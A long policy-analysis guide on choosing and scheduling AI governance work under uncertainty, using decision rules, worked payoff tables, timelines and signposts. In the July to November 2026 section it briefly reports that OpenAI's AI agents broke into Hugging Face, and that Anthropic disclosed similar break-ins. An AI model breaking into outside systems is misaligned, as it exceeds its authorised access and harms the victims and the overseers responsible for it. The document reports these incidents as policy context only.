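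In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe an early study by Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax. Robalino and Lempert built a computer model of an economy and gave each uncertain number in it a plausible range. A search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of those numbers to represent possible futures. To keep the analysis manageable, they varied only the five numbers that mattered most to the decision.

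One study compared a tax, a subsidy and both together, and scored each by its regret, the gap between its result in a given future and that of the best policy for that future. Using both could do better than the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and the technology either improved with scale or spread as people learned from using it. The last step is to search the remaining combinations for counterexamples. Officials who disagree about the probabilities can still agree on the conditions under which one policy does better than another, and then debate whether those conditions hold.

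A researcher can do a rough version by hand. In the three-year comparison of levers, national law does better than company commitments whenever its chance of adoption, multiplied by the share of covered risk it removes, exceeds about 0.16. If the law has an even chance of adoption, it has to cut that risk by about 32%. The plan therefore fails if sponsors win votes by dropping the audits, as they did in California. The researcher might then draft a cheaper audit clause that sponsors would be less tempted to drop, and test the plan again.

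Nobody seems to have run the full computational method on AI policy yet. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, calls this a blind spot and suggests a shared model that think tanks could adapt to generate tens of thousands of futures. The proposal concedes that think tanks using the same model would tend to make the same mistakes. A bigger difficulty is that nobody has a trustworthy model of Congress or the Chinese leadership, so thousands of runs might all rest on the same wrong theory.

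Simpler stress tests have already proved useful. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing out, step by step, how a policy would play out if everyone followed their incentives. When the group tried this with a US–China pause, it realised that much of the verification technology the pause needed didn't exist, so it added a crash research programme earlier in the scenario and changed its own priorities. The group warns that a detailed story can seem likelier than it is, so one scenario isn't enough. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

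*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the reasoning behind RDM to companies' safety frameworks. Planning around a forecast tends to produce gridlock when people disagree about the assumptions and overconfidence when they agree. Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for specified emergencies. They could do this without agreeing on how likely any emergency is. Mengesha acknowledges that companies may resist because vagueness gives them room to bargain.

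### One table, several answers

The figures in this table and the calculations based on them are illustrative. A researcher can work for a year on international coordination, national regulation or company commitments, or divide the year equally among all three. Congress may pass a serious AI safety law (a 40% chance), it may stay gridlocked (45%), or the United States and China may open serious talks (15%). Payoffs are in units of risk reduction.

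| Option | Congress acts | Gridlock | US–China opening | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 7 |
| National law | 8 | 1 | 4 | 4.25 | 6 |
| International agreement | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1.9 | 7 |
| Equal split | 4 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 3.05 | 4.3 |

The expected value of national law is 0.40 × 8 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 = 4.25, the highest of the four. Its largest regret is 6 units, in the US–China opening, where it yields 4 and international work would have yielded 10. The equal split is not the best choice in any future, but it is never more than 4.3 units short of the best.

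Choosing by expected value requires probabilities, but rough ones are enough if the same option wins across the plausible range. If the chance of an opening is held at 15%, national law beats company commitments as long as Congress has more than a 22% chance of acting. If the other two futures keep their relative odds, international work beats national law only when the chance of an opening exceeds about 39%. If the estimates of everyone whose judgement she respects fall within those limits, she can choose national law without needing more precise probabilities. However, forecasters in July gave only a 21% chance of a federal safety statute or executive order during 2026, which is uncomfortably close to the first limit.

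The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, and it needs payoffs but no probabilities. The economist Charles Manski favours it, and argues in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025) that a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best choice in every future. The rule suits someone, such as the head of a foundation, who has no credible probabilities and must answer to people with conflicting views. Its weakness is that it gives the opening the same weight at a probability of 15% as it would at 1%.

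Putting 54% of the year into national law, 46% into international work and nothing into companies does better under this rule than an equal split, lowering the largest regret to 3.2. But that split yields only about half a unit in gridlock, the most likely future, so few people who believed the probabilities would choose it.

A more cautious rule, maximin, picks the option with the best worst result. Here that means company commitments, which score 3 whatever happens. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, treats minimax regret as less conservative than maximin and finds that no method gives policymakers a single robust answer. Maximin makes sense if a bad result would be ruinous, as it might be for a small organisation that will lose its funding unless it shows results within the year. Otherwise it is too cautious, because choosing company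 commitments over national law gains only 2 units if Congress is gridlocked and loses 5 if Congress acts.

Supporters of RDM often recommend satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough in as many futures as possible. If she needs 3 units, company commitments pass in all three futures. If she needs 4, they pass in none, while national law and the equal split each pass in two. The rule is most convincing when the threshold comes from outside the analysis, for example when a government has already declared a level of risk unacceptable.

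Mogensen and Thorstad worry that measures of robustness implicitly reintroduce probabilities. If the researcher averages results equally across the three futures, she gives the opening a one in three chance, more than double her own estimate. They suggest that this worry may be answerable. Still, anyone who says that a plan works in most futures should explain why those futures deserve equal weight.

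### What it is worth to know more

If the researcher could learn what was going to happen, she would work on national law if Congress was going to act, on company commitments if there was going to be gridlock, and on an international agreement if talks were going to open. Her expected result would be 0.40 × 8 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.15 × 10 = 6.05, compared with 4.25 without that knowledge. Research into feasibility could therefore add at most 1.8 to her expected result. If payoffs are proportional to the time she has left, she should spend at most 30% of the year, about three and a half months, on that research, even if it would give her perfect foresight.

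Most studies answer only one question. Learning for certain whether a US–China opening is coming would be worth 0.9, because she would switch to international work if it were. Learning whether Congress will act would be worth slightly less, 0.75, even though Congress acting is much more likely than an opening. Information has value here only when it changes what she does, and if Congress were going to act, she would carry on with national law as planned.

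Errors sharply reduce a study's value. A study of the opening that is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is an opening, is worth only 0.07. Openings are rare in this example, so a prediction of one would be wrong more often than right and would barely justify a switch. She should spend no more than about four working days on such a study. Before starting any feasibility research, it helps to write down which finding would change the plan and how reliable it would have to be.

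### Work that keeps its value

Option value is the benefit of being able to choose later, when more is known. Some work has high option value because several approaches need it. A good method for testing models can go into a company's framework, an auditor's standard or a treaty. A clear definition of an AI incident would help both Congress and the officials who run the US–China channel. Research on verification is useful with or without a treaty.

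Narayanan and colleagues recommend investing in what several governance proposals all need, so that policymakers can act now and keep their choices open. Sarma and colleagues prioritize technical expertise, evaluation, capability tracking and forums for international coordination. These are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, whereas some aggressive safety requirements make sense only if it arrives soon.

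The table can show how much flexibility is worth. Suppose the future becomes clear after six months, but anyone who starts on national law has to stay with it all year because of the contacts and drafts involved. Starting there gives an expected 4.25. If she spends the first six months on testing methods instead, she can spend the second six on the best lever, which is worth half of 6.05, or about 3.0. The testing work is then the better start if it is worth more than about 1.2 in itself, even though six months of national work is worth 2.1 on average. Uncertainty makes this threshold lower, since the testing work would have to be worth 4 if she already knew that Congress would act.

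This advantage depends on how hard it is to change course. If she could move from national law to any other lever at midyear without loss, starting on national law would be worth 5.15. The testing work would then have to be worth more than 2.1 to beat it.

Keeping options open is compatible with taking action. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, distinguishes waiting, which preserves a firm's choice but builds no capability inside it, from a small pilot, which costs something but does build capability. A trial exchange of incident reports between two agencies would be such a pilot. In the example, a researcher who only waited for six months would end the year with about 3.0, less than if she had started on national law at once. A dangerous capability could also arrive during the wait. If its median arrival time is two years and its monthly chance of arriving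 is constant, there is a 16% chance that it arrives in those six months.

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds the same trade-off in climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may be near. Both cases partly apply to AI. People may learn a great deal within a few months about whether companies keep their promises, but they might not get the most informative evidence about loss of control until it happens.

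Governments face a similar choice over how fast to let a technology grow. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator who doesn't know how a firm learns about a potentially dangerous technology. Scaling it up brings knowledge but may do irreversible harm, and waiting delays the benefits. In the model, an adaptive cap on the growth rate gives the best worst-case guarantee. This is a theoretical argument for limiting the pace of growth rather than halting it permanently or leaving it unlimited. It has little bearing on AI unless a regulator can measure growth in capabilities and enforce the cap.

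Laws can have option value too. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving policymakers the means to act early and at scale, under rules that adapt quickly to changing conditions. By that standard, the FRONTIER Act's thresholds are too rigid, because officials could raise them but not lower them.

### Spreading or concentrating

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, uses an imaginary disease, "x-pox", to argue for diversifying. The disease kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the population, exactly half survive.

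If each treatment is equally likely to work, splitting patients between them doesn't change the expected number of survivors, so the argument for splitting rests on avoiding the worst case. The argument becomes much stronger if people fall ill in two waves, because splitting the first wave reveals which treatment works and the agency can then save everyone in the second. AI governance can benefit in the same way when results arrive soon enough to guide the next round of work.

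For a choice between a familiar option worth *W* and a new one worth somewhere between *L* and *U*, Manski shows that the largest regret is smallest when the new option's share is

(*U* − *W*)/(*U* − *L*).

If company work is worth a known 3 units and national work is worth between 1 and 8, national work should get 5/7 of the effort, or about 71%. The share changes as evidence narrows the range. If the lower limit for national work rose above 3, national work would get all the effort.

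An equal split needs a special justification. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a finance result that dividing money equally comes close to the best possible worst-case outcome when all the options are highly and similarly uncertain. The options in the table don't meet that condition, because company work has the same value in every future.

Splitting can also leave every effort too small to matter. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski 2008) makes an exception to its advice where fixed costs are large. They often are in policy work, because a newcomer has to learn a field and earn people's trust before she can contribute. If a lever yields nothing until it gets half a year of work, the equal three-way split achieves nothing in every future, and its largest regret is 10. Splitting the year equally between national law and an international agreement is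 still reasonable, with a largest regret of only 3.5. A foundation can also fund all three levers while each researcher it supports concentrates on one, much as a community can divide its patients between two treatments when each patient can receive only one.

The minimax-regret choice also depends on which options and futures the table includes. If we add a fifth option, work with state legislatures, with payoffs of 0, 9 and 1, national law still has the highest expected value, at 4.25 against 4.2. But the best possible result in gridlock is now 9, which raises the equal split's largest regret to 7.7 and makes company commitments, at 7, the minimax-regret choice. The new option changes the ranking of the old ones even though neither rule selects it. Removing a future can also change the choice. Without the US–China opening, and with only the original four options, national law has the smallest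 maximum regret, at 2.

Someone who wants a particular answer can often get it by editing the list of futures and options. In the discussion of *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer accepts that the choice of futures can be arbitrary but says there are methods for selecting relevant ones, though these still require judgement. A simple safeguard is to let a colleague who disagrees with the plan add futures and options before anyone fills in the payoffs.

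People can also use caution to avoid making a judgement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people can defend almost any precaution by citing a remote catastrophe. A researcher can likewise call the uncertainty deep to avoid telling a colleague that his treaty has little chance. But robust choices needn't be timid. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) worked out the best climate policy under each of 100 model structures, tested every policy against a range of futures and picked the one with the smallest maximum regret. Robustness favoured faster emissions cuts.

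The expected value of the equal split is the average of the other three, so it can never exceed the best of them, whatever the probabilities. By her own estimates, a researcher who chooses it gives up 1.2 units, more than a quarter of what she could expect from national law, to protect against being badly wrong. That may be reasonable for a foundation with several projects, but one person with a single year should be able to explain why she accepts the loss.

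## Turning the choice into a work plan

Two people can agree on every estimate about the three approaches and still be right to work on different ones, because the value of a year's work depends on who does it.

### Fitting the plan to the person

In the three-year example, raising the chance that company commitments are adopted by one percentage point removes 0.0315% of the risk. The same increase removes 0.045% for a national law and 0.081% for an international agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's work by an adviser to a committee in Congress could add three points to a law's chance of adoption and 0.1 points to each of the other two. A think-tank researcher in Singapore might add 0.1 points for company commitments, 0.2 for an American law and 0.8 for an international agreement.

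A policy employee at one of the five largest developers might add half a point for the law and 0.1 for an agreement. But her best contribution to company commitments is to make her employer's policy stricter. In the same example, raising *d* from 0.10 to 0.11 for every company was worth 0.28%. If her company accounts for a fifth of the risk that commitments cover, raising *d* by the same amount there alone is worth about 0.06%.

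| Person | Company commitments | National law | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser in Congress | 0.003% | **0.135%** | 0.008% |
| Researcher in Singapore | 0.003% | 0.009% | **0.065%** |
| Policy employee at a developer | **0.057%** | 0.023% | 0.008% |

The employee has the best access of the three but is the least free to use it. Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI fired in October blamed "fear and unclear rules" for holding back safety work. She should find out early what she may share, since a legislator can't use evidence that has to stay inside the company.

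The researcher in Singapore may do best to address her work to her own government. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) warn that countries that haven't prepared for an AI crisis will have other countries' rules imposed on them afterwards. A small country with a good text ready might be able to offer it when the US and China need one.

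A funder can support all three people, giving each more money until an extra dollar would do as much good with any one of them as with the others. Her harder choice is how to divide the money between work that produces results soon and work that takes years.

### One horizon or several

The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, also argues for planning with a distribution instead of a single date. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of progress. Even Kokotajlo's forecast had a wide spread in March 2026. It implied a 28% chance that AI matching top experts at nearly every intellectual task would arrive during the current presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still.

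Ord concludes that slow projects lose less value than people assume. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he sees a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He wants governments to hedge more against early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI safety neglect projects that take five years or more.

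In the discussion of *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the top commenter accepted the wide range of possible arrival dates but still thought most people should focus on AI arriving early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, the companies and leaders involved will be familiar, and the risk will be higher. The commenter also expected work aimed at early dates to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late dates would be if AI came early. Another commenter doubted that the field hedges well even now, because researchers working on problems other than alignment rarely ask how anyone would solve them if AI came soon.

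The disagreement is mainly about leverage, meaning how much a person's work matters if AI arrives at a given time. The top commenter gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Suppose, with invented weights, that work matters three times as much in the earliest period as after five years, and twice as much in between. The three periods then get 43%, 29% and 29% of the total weight, so the earliest has the highest priority. With equal weights, the earliest period gets 25% and the period after five years gets 50%.

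Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, suggests that which timeline to plan for depends on what someone can contribute. It finds that work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated within two to ten years. People who can start work at once have the most leverage near the short end of that range. Funders have the most near the long end, because a new field can't absorb billions of dollars in a year or two. The note also estimates that, if people avoid a takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more with full automation around 2035 than in 2027. Focusing on the earlier date therefore makes sense for an individual only if she could reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more in that case than in the later one.

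It seems right that an experienced adviser can plan for one early horizon, while a funder should also pay for work that matures in the 2030s, such as building up AI safety research in China. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of one's forecast. On Kokotajlo's figures from March, that falls soon after the next US president takes office in January 2029. The exact date matters little for a six-month plan, but it should make a mid-career researcher hesitate before starting a four-year doctorate.

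### Policy windows

Even on an early horizon, policy is hard to change in most months. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon explained why change tends to come in bursts. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) summarises his framework as the meeting of three "streams": a problem that people take seriously, a proposal for dealing with it, and political conditions that favour action. The short period when they meet, and policy can change, is called a policy window. In the Gulf monarchies that the paper studies, leaders' long-term national plans shape all three streams, so a researcher there would do better to fit her proposal to such a plan than to wait for public pressure.

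An AI accident mainly affects the problem stream, as *The AI Safety community* points out. Somebody still has to supply the proposal and the political support, and there may be no time to write the proposal once the policy window opens. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* quotes Friedman's view that what governments do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around." In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm writes that the groups that shape the response to a crisis are usually those that already have a refined proposal and know the people who need to hear it.

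Wilkinson and colleagues, like Leicht, want modular agreements that officials can adopt quickly. They find that governments in a crisis mostly speed up existing mechanisms, so they also want AI safety institutes to have crisis powers with triggers defined in advance.

A smaller organisation can prepare a runbook, which is a list of specific tasks for a crisis. *You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a memo from early 2026, recommends that every AI policy organisation write a runbook for the one to three crises it thinks most likely and update it twice a year. Its author later heard that this kind of planning had helped some groups respond to the Hugging Face incident.

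Preparation can also speed up bad policy. The memo's example is the United States after the September 2001 attacks, when officials turned existing reports into intelligence reforms but also returned to an old enemy and invaded Iraq. Policy windows can also open slowly. One reader of the memo noted that the New Deal came three and a half years after the 1929 crash. A researcher therefore needs proposals she would defend even when there is no crisis, and the patience to keep offering them after public attention fades.

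### From July to November 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models the same day, and two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later. A serious bill takes more than two days to write, so both were almost certainly well advanced before OpenAI's disclosure.

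Most of what followed also built on something older.

| Result | When | What existed before the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Bills on testing and on shutting models down | 21 and 23 July | Drafts, in all likelihood |
| White House accord | 29 September | Talks between the White House and the companies on voluntary standards, already advanced by 1 July |
| US–China channel for reporting incidents | September | An agreement in May to restart official talks on AI |
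| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | 15 October | METR's earlier reviews of the company's risk reports |

Lawmakers used the incident to promote proposals they already had. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that Jay Obernolte cited it as a reason to give CAISI more resources. After Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins on 30 July, Lori Trahan called for hearings and progress on the FRONTIER Act.

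AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for slowing or suspending development in early June and that Altman raised the idea in late July. An Anthropic researcher resigned in protest in early September, and Amodei's essay calling for pacing followed within days.

By then the public had a problem to worry about and Congress had several bills, but the political conditions for passing one were still missing. Rugaber and colleagues report that on the morning of the accord, Trump promised not to limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. The next day a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI, which Altman declined to attend (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why developers shouldn't just pay for the damage their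 systems cause. Ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, there was a voluntary accord but no federal law. The November elections then changed who would control Congress, but Trump could still veto its bills.

### Testing two plans from January 2026

Back-testing a plan means working out how it would have done if someone had adopted it earlier, using only what that person could have known then. Consider two hypothetical researchers who each planned the whole of 2026 in January. One put all her time into company commitments, and the other put hers into a treaty between the United States and China.

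| | Company commitments only | Treaty only |
|---|---|---|
| Ready by July | Model terms for outside evaluators; contacts among safety staff at three companies | A full draft treaty limiting large training runs; contacts in two foreign ministries |
| Who could have used it | Companies and evaluators negotiating access from September to November; whoever sets standards for the accord's auditors | Officials setting up the incident channel, if the treaty had a separate annex on incidents |
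| What it missed | The audit clause in the Illinois law; the FRONTIER Act; the change of control in Congress; the US–China talks | The evaluator contracts; all the state and federal bills; the powers a government would need at home to keep the treaty |

The company plan would have done better. Anthropic and OpenAI needed detailed terms for evaluators within weeks, and a researcher with a draft on the right to publish could have sent it to both. But she would still have fallen behind the companies, because by September OpenAI was urging Congress to require testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. She would have had no clause ready for a legislator who wanted to act on this.

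The treaty plan's main fault was that officials had to adopt all of it or none. Trump and Xi created a channel without saying publicly what counts as an incident, so a two-page annex defining the term could have been useful even though nobody wanted the other hundred pages. Splitting the treaty into parts that officials could adopt separately would have taken little work in January.

Both researchers could have foreseen more than they might claim afterwards. The midterm elections and the start of EU enforcement on 2 August were already scheduled, and Wilkinson and colleagues listed loss of control among the possible crises four months before the incident. But nobody could have known in January that an OpenAI test in July would be the trigger, or that Altman and Musk would endorse Amodei's essay within a day.

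One year is also a very small sample. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, the treaty researcher's work might have been the most in demand that autumn. The safer lesson is that both plans should have begun by defining an AI incident, because the companies, Congress and the US–China channel could all have used that definition whatever the trigger was.

### Writing signposts

A signpost needs an observable event, a date for checking it, a threshold and a stated change to the plan. "Watch relations with China" is no use as a signpost because it gives no way to tell when to act.

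The threshold for switching should require evidence strong enough to justify the switch. In the earlier example with three possible futures, the researcher put the chance of a US–China opening at 15%, and switching to international work made sense only above about 39%. Those chances correspond to odds of 0.18 and 0.64, so the evidence has to be about 3.6 times as likely if an opening is coming as if it isn't.

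Suppose, with invented figures, that a warm joint statement has a 90% chance of appearing if an opening is coming and a 70% chance if it isn't. Seeing one raises her estimate of an opening only to 18%. Suppose also that a published text on how the incident channel works has a 40% chance of appearing if an opening is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. Seeing that text alone raises her estimate to 41%, which is just enough to change the plan. If no text appears, her estimate falls to 11% and the plan stays as it is.

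The following signposts suit a researcher who works mainly on American law.

| Event | When to check | Threshold | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 summit in Miami, 14–15 December 2026 | 22 December 2026 | Both governments publish who staffs the incident channel or which incidents count | Move 150 hours to incident thresholds and verification |
| EU investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI | 29 January 2027 | The Commission opens formal proceedings that cover internal research | Send the incident definition and evaluator terms to the EU's AI Office |
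| New Congress, from 3 January 2027 | 26 February 2027 | The House committee responsible for the FRONTIER Act schedules a hearing on frontier AI | If it hasn't, move half the remaining briefing time to state legislatures |
| Final text of the FRONTIER Act | 26 March 2027 | The text is public, keeps yearly audits and has a Republican co-sponsor | If the audits are gone, offer a cheaper clause; if no Republican has signed on, put state bills first |
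| First use of the US–China channel | 30 days after the next known incident that affects both countries | Either government confirms that it sent or received an alert | If neither does, stop citing the channel as a working precedent |

The researcher should expect little from the G20 summit in Miami. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) confirms that China will take part, but TRT World's *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit* reports that Trump wants the agenda to include "eliminating burdensome regulations". Ng reports that the trade truce between the United States and China runs only until 10 January 2027. If it lapses, even a good summit text would be weaker evidence of an opening for international coordination.

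If Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, creates a select panel on AI, she should brief its staff too. He hasn't ruled one out, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

Governments may keep the first use of the US–China channel secret, so a lack of news about it is weaker evidence than the lack of a hearing. The signpost therefore changes only what she says about the channel, not how she spends her time.

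### A six-month plan

Suppose this researcher works at an American think tank and has 840 hours between 4 January and 18 June 2027 (24 weeks of 35 hours). The hours below are invented. She can draft the audit clause fairly quickly because she starts from the FRONTIER Act's July text.

| Task | Hours | Due | What exists at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI incident | 80 | 22 January | Two pages, tested against the incidents of 2026 |
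| Short audit clause for state bills | 90 | 12 February | A text that one legislator's office has agreed to read |
| Crisis runbook and one rehearsal | 50 | 26 February | A task list with names, telephone numbers and draft texts |
| Full audit and reporting clauses for the federal bill | 200 | 9 April | A strong version and a cheaper one |
| Standard terms for embedded evaluators | 90 | 7 May | A model contract with comments from two evaluators |
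| Briefings for congressional and state staff of both parties | 190 | Throughout | A record of who asked for what |
| Monthly reviews of the signposts | 40 | Last Friday of each month | A dated note on what changed and why |
| Reserve for a crisis | 100 | Release on 7 May if unused | Time to act without abandoning another task |

The clauses and briefings take 480 hours, or 57% of the total. No task is purely international, but the incident definition can serve the US–China channel as well as Congress.

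She should check what others are doing before she writes anything. According to Crowell & Moring and Lau and colleagues, at least five American proposals already include incident reporting: the FRONTIER Act, Warner's testing bill, a bill on reporting AI flaws, a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell and another from Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed. A sixth proposal would add almost nothing, but a definition of an incident that all five could share might be very useful, because companies and regulators could compare incidents across whatever laws pass.

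The runbook also needs to name who will receive the two-page definition the day after the next AI incident. An obvious recipient is the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members from both parties and plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response.

Four rules govern changes to the plan:

1. Between monthly reviews, only a crisis or a signpost that has met its threshold can move hours from one task to another.
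2. A crisis means an incident that leads a congressional committee, a governor or a head of government to ask for proposals within a week. She then spends the reserve, following the runbook, and pushes other deadlines back if she has to.
3. If nobody in a position to use the audit clause has asked for a copy or suggested a change by 30 April, she stops work on it and asks three of the people she briefed why.
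4. Every change goes into the dated note, with the evidence for it, so that she can back-test the plan in July.

She will want to break the stopping rule more than any other, because by then she will have spent nearly 300 hours on the clauses. She can't recover those hours, so she should compare only what the remaining weeks could achieve on each task.

The other people in the table of gains would change the plan's tasks more than its rules. The adviser in Congress could replace most of the drafting with negotiating a text, while the employee at a developer might spend 200 hours on her company's next safety framework. A funder might pay one group to write the incident definition and another to research verification, and keep a tenth of her budget for a crisis.

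### Common errors

| Error | How it shows | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Counting announcements as results | The progress report lists signatures and summits. In October 2026 the White House still hadn't explained how its accord would work in practice | Ask what a developer did differently last month because of it |
| Staying with the lever one knows | Every signpost, whichever way it turns out, leads to the same work | Have a colleague from another field estimate the gains |
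| Taking compliance for effect | Every company has published its framework, and none has changed a test or delayed a release | Compare practice before and after the rule |
| Ignoring what others already do | The new draft resembles three existing bills, and their sponsors haven't heard of it | List everyone working on the same clause before starting |
| Preparing only the complete solution | An official asks for two pages and gets a hundred | Write each part so that someone could adopt it alone |
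| Changing the plan with the news | The priorities have changed three times since January, but no signpost has met its threshold | Reread the dated notes and look for the evidence |
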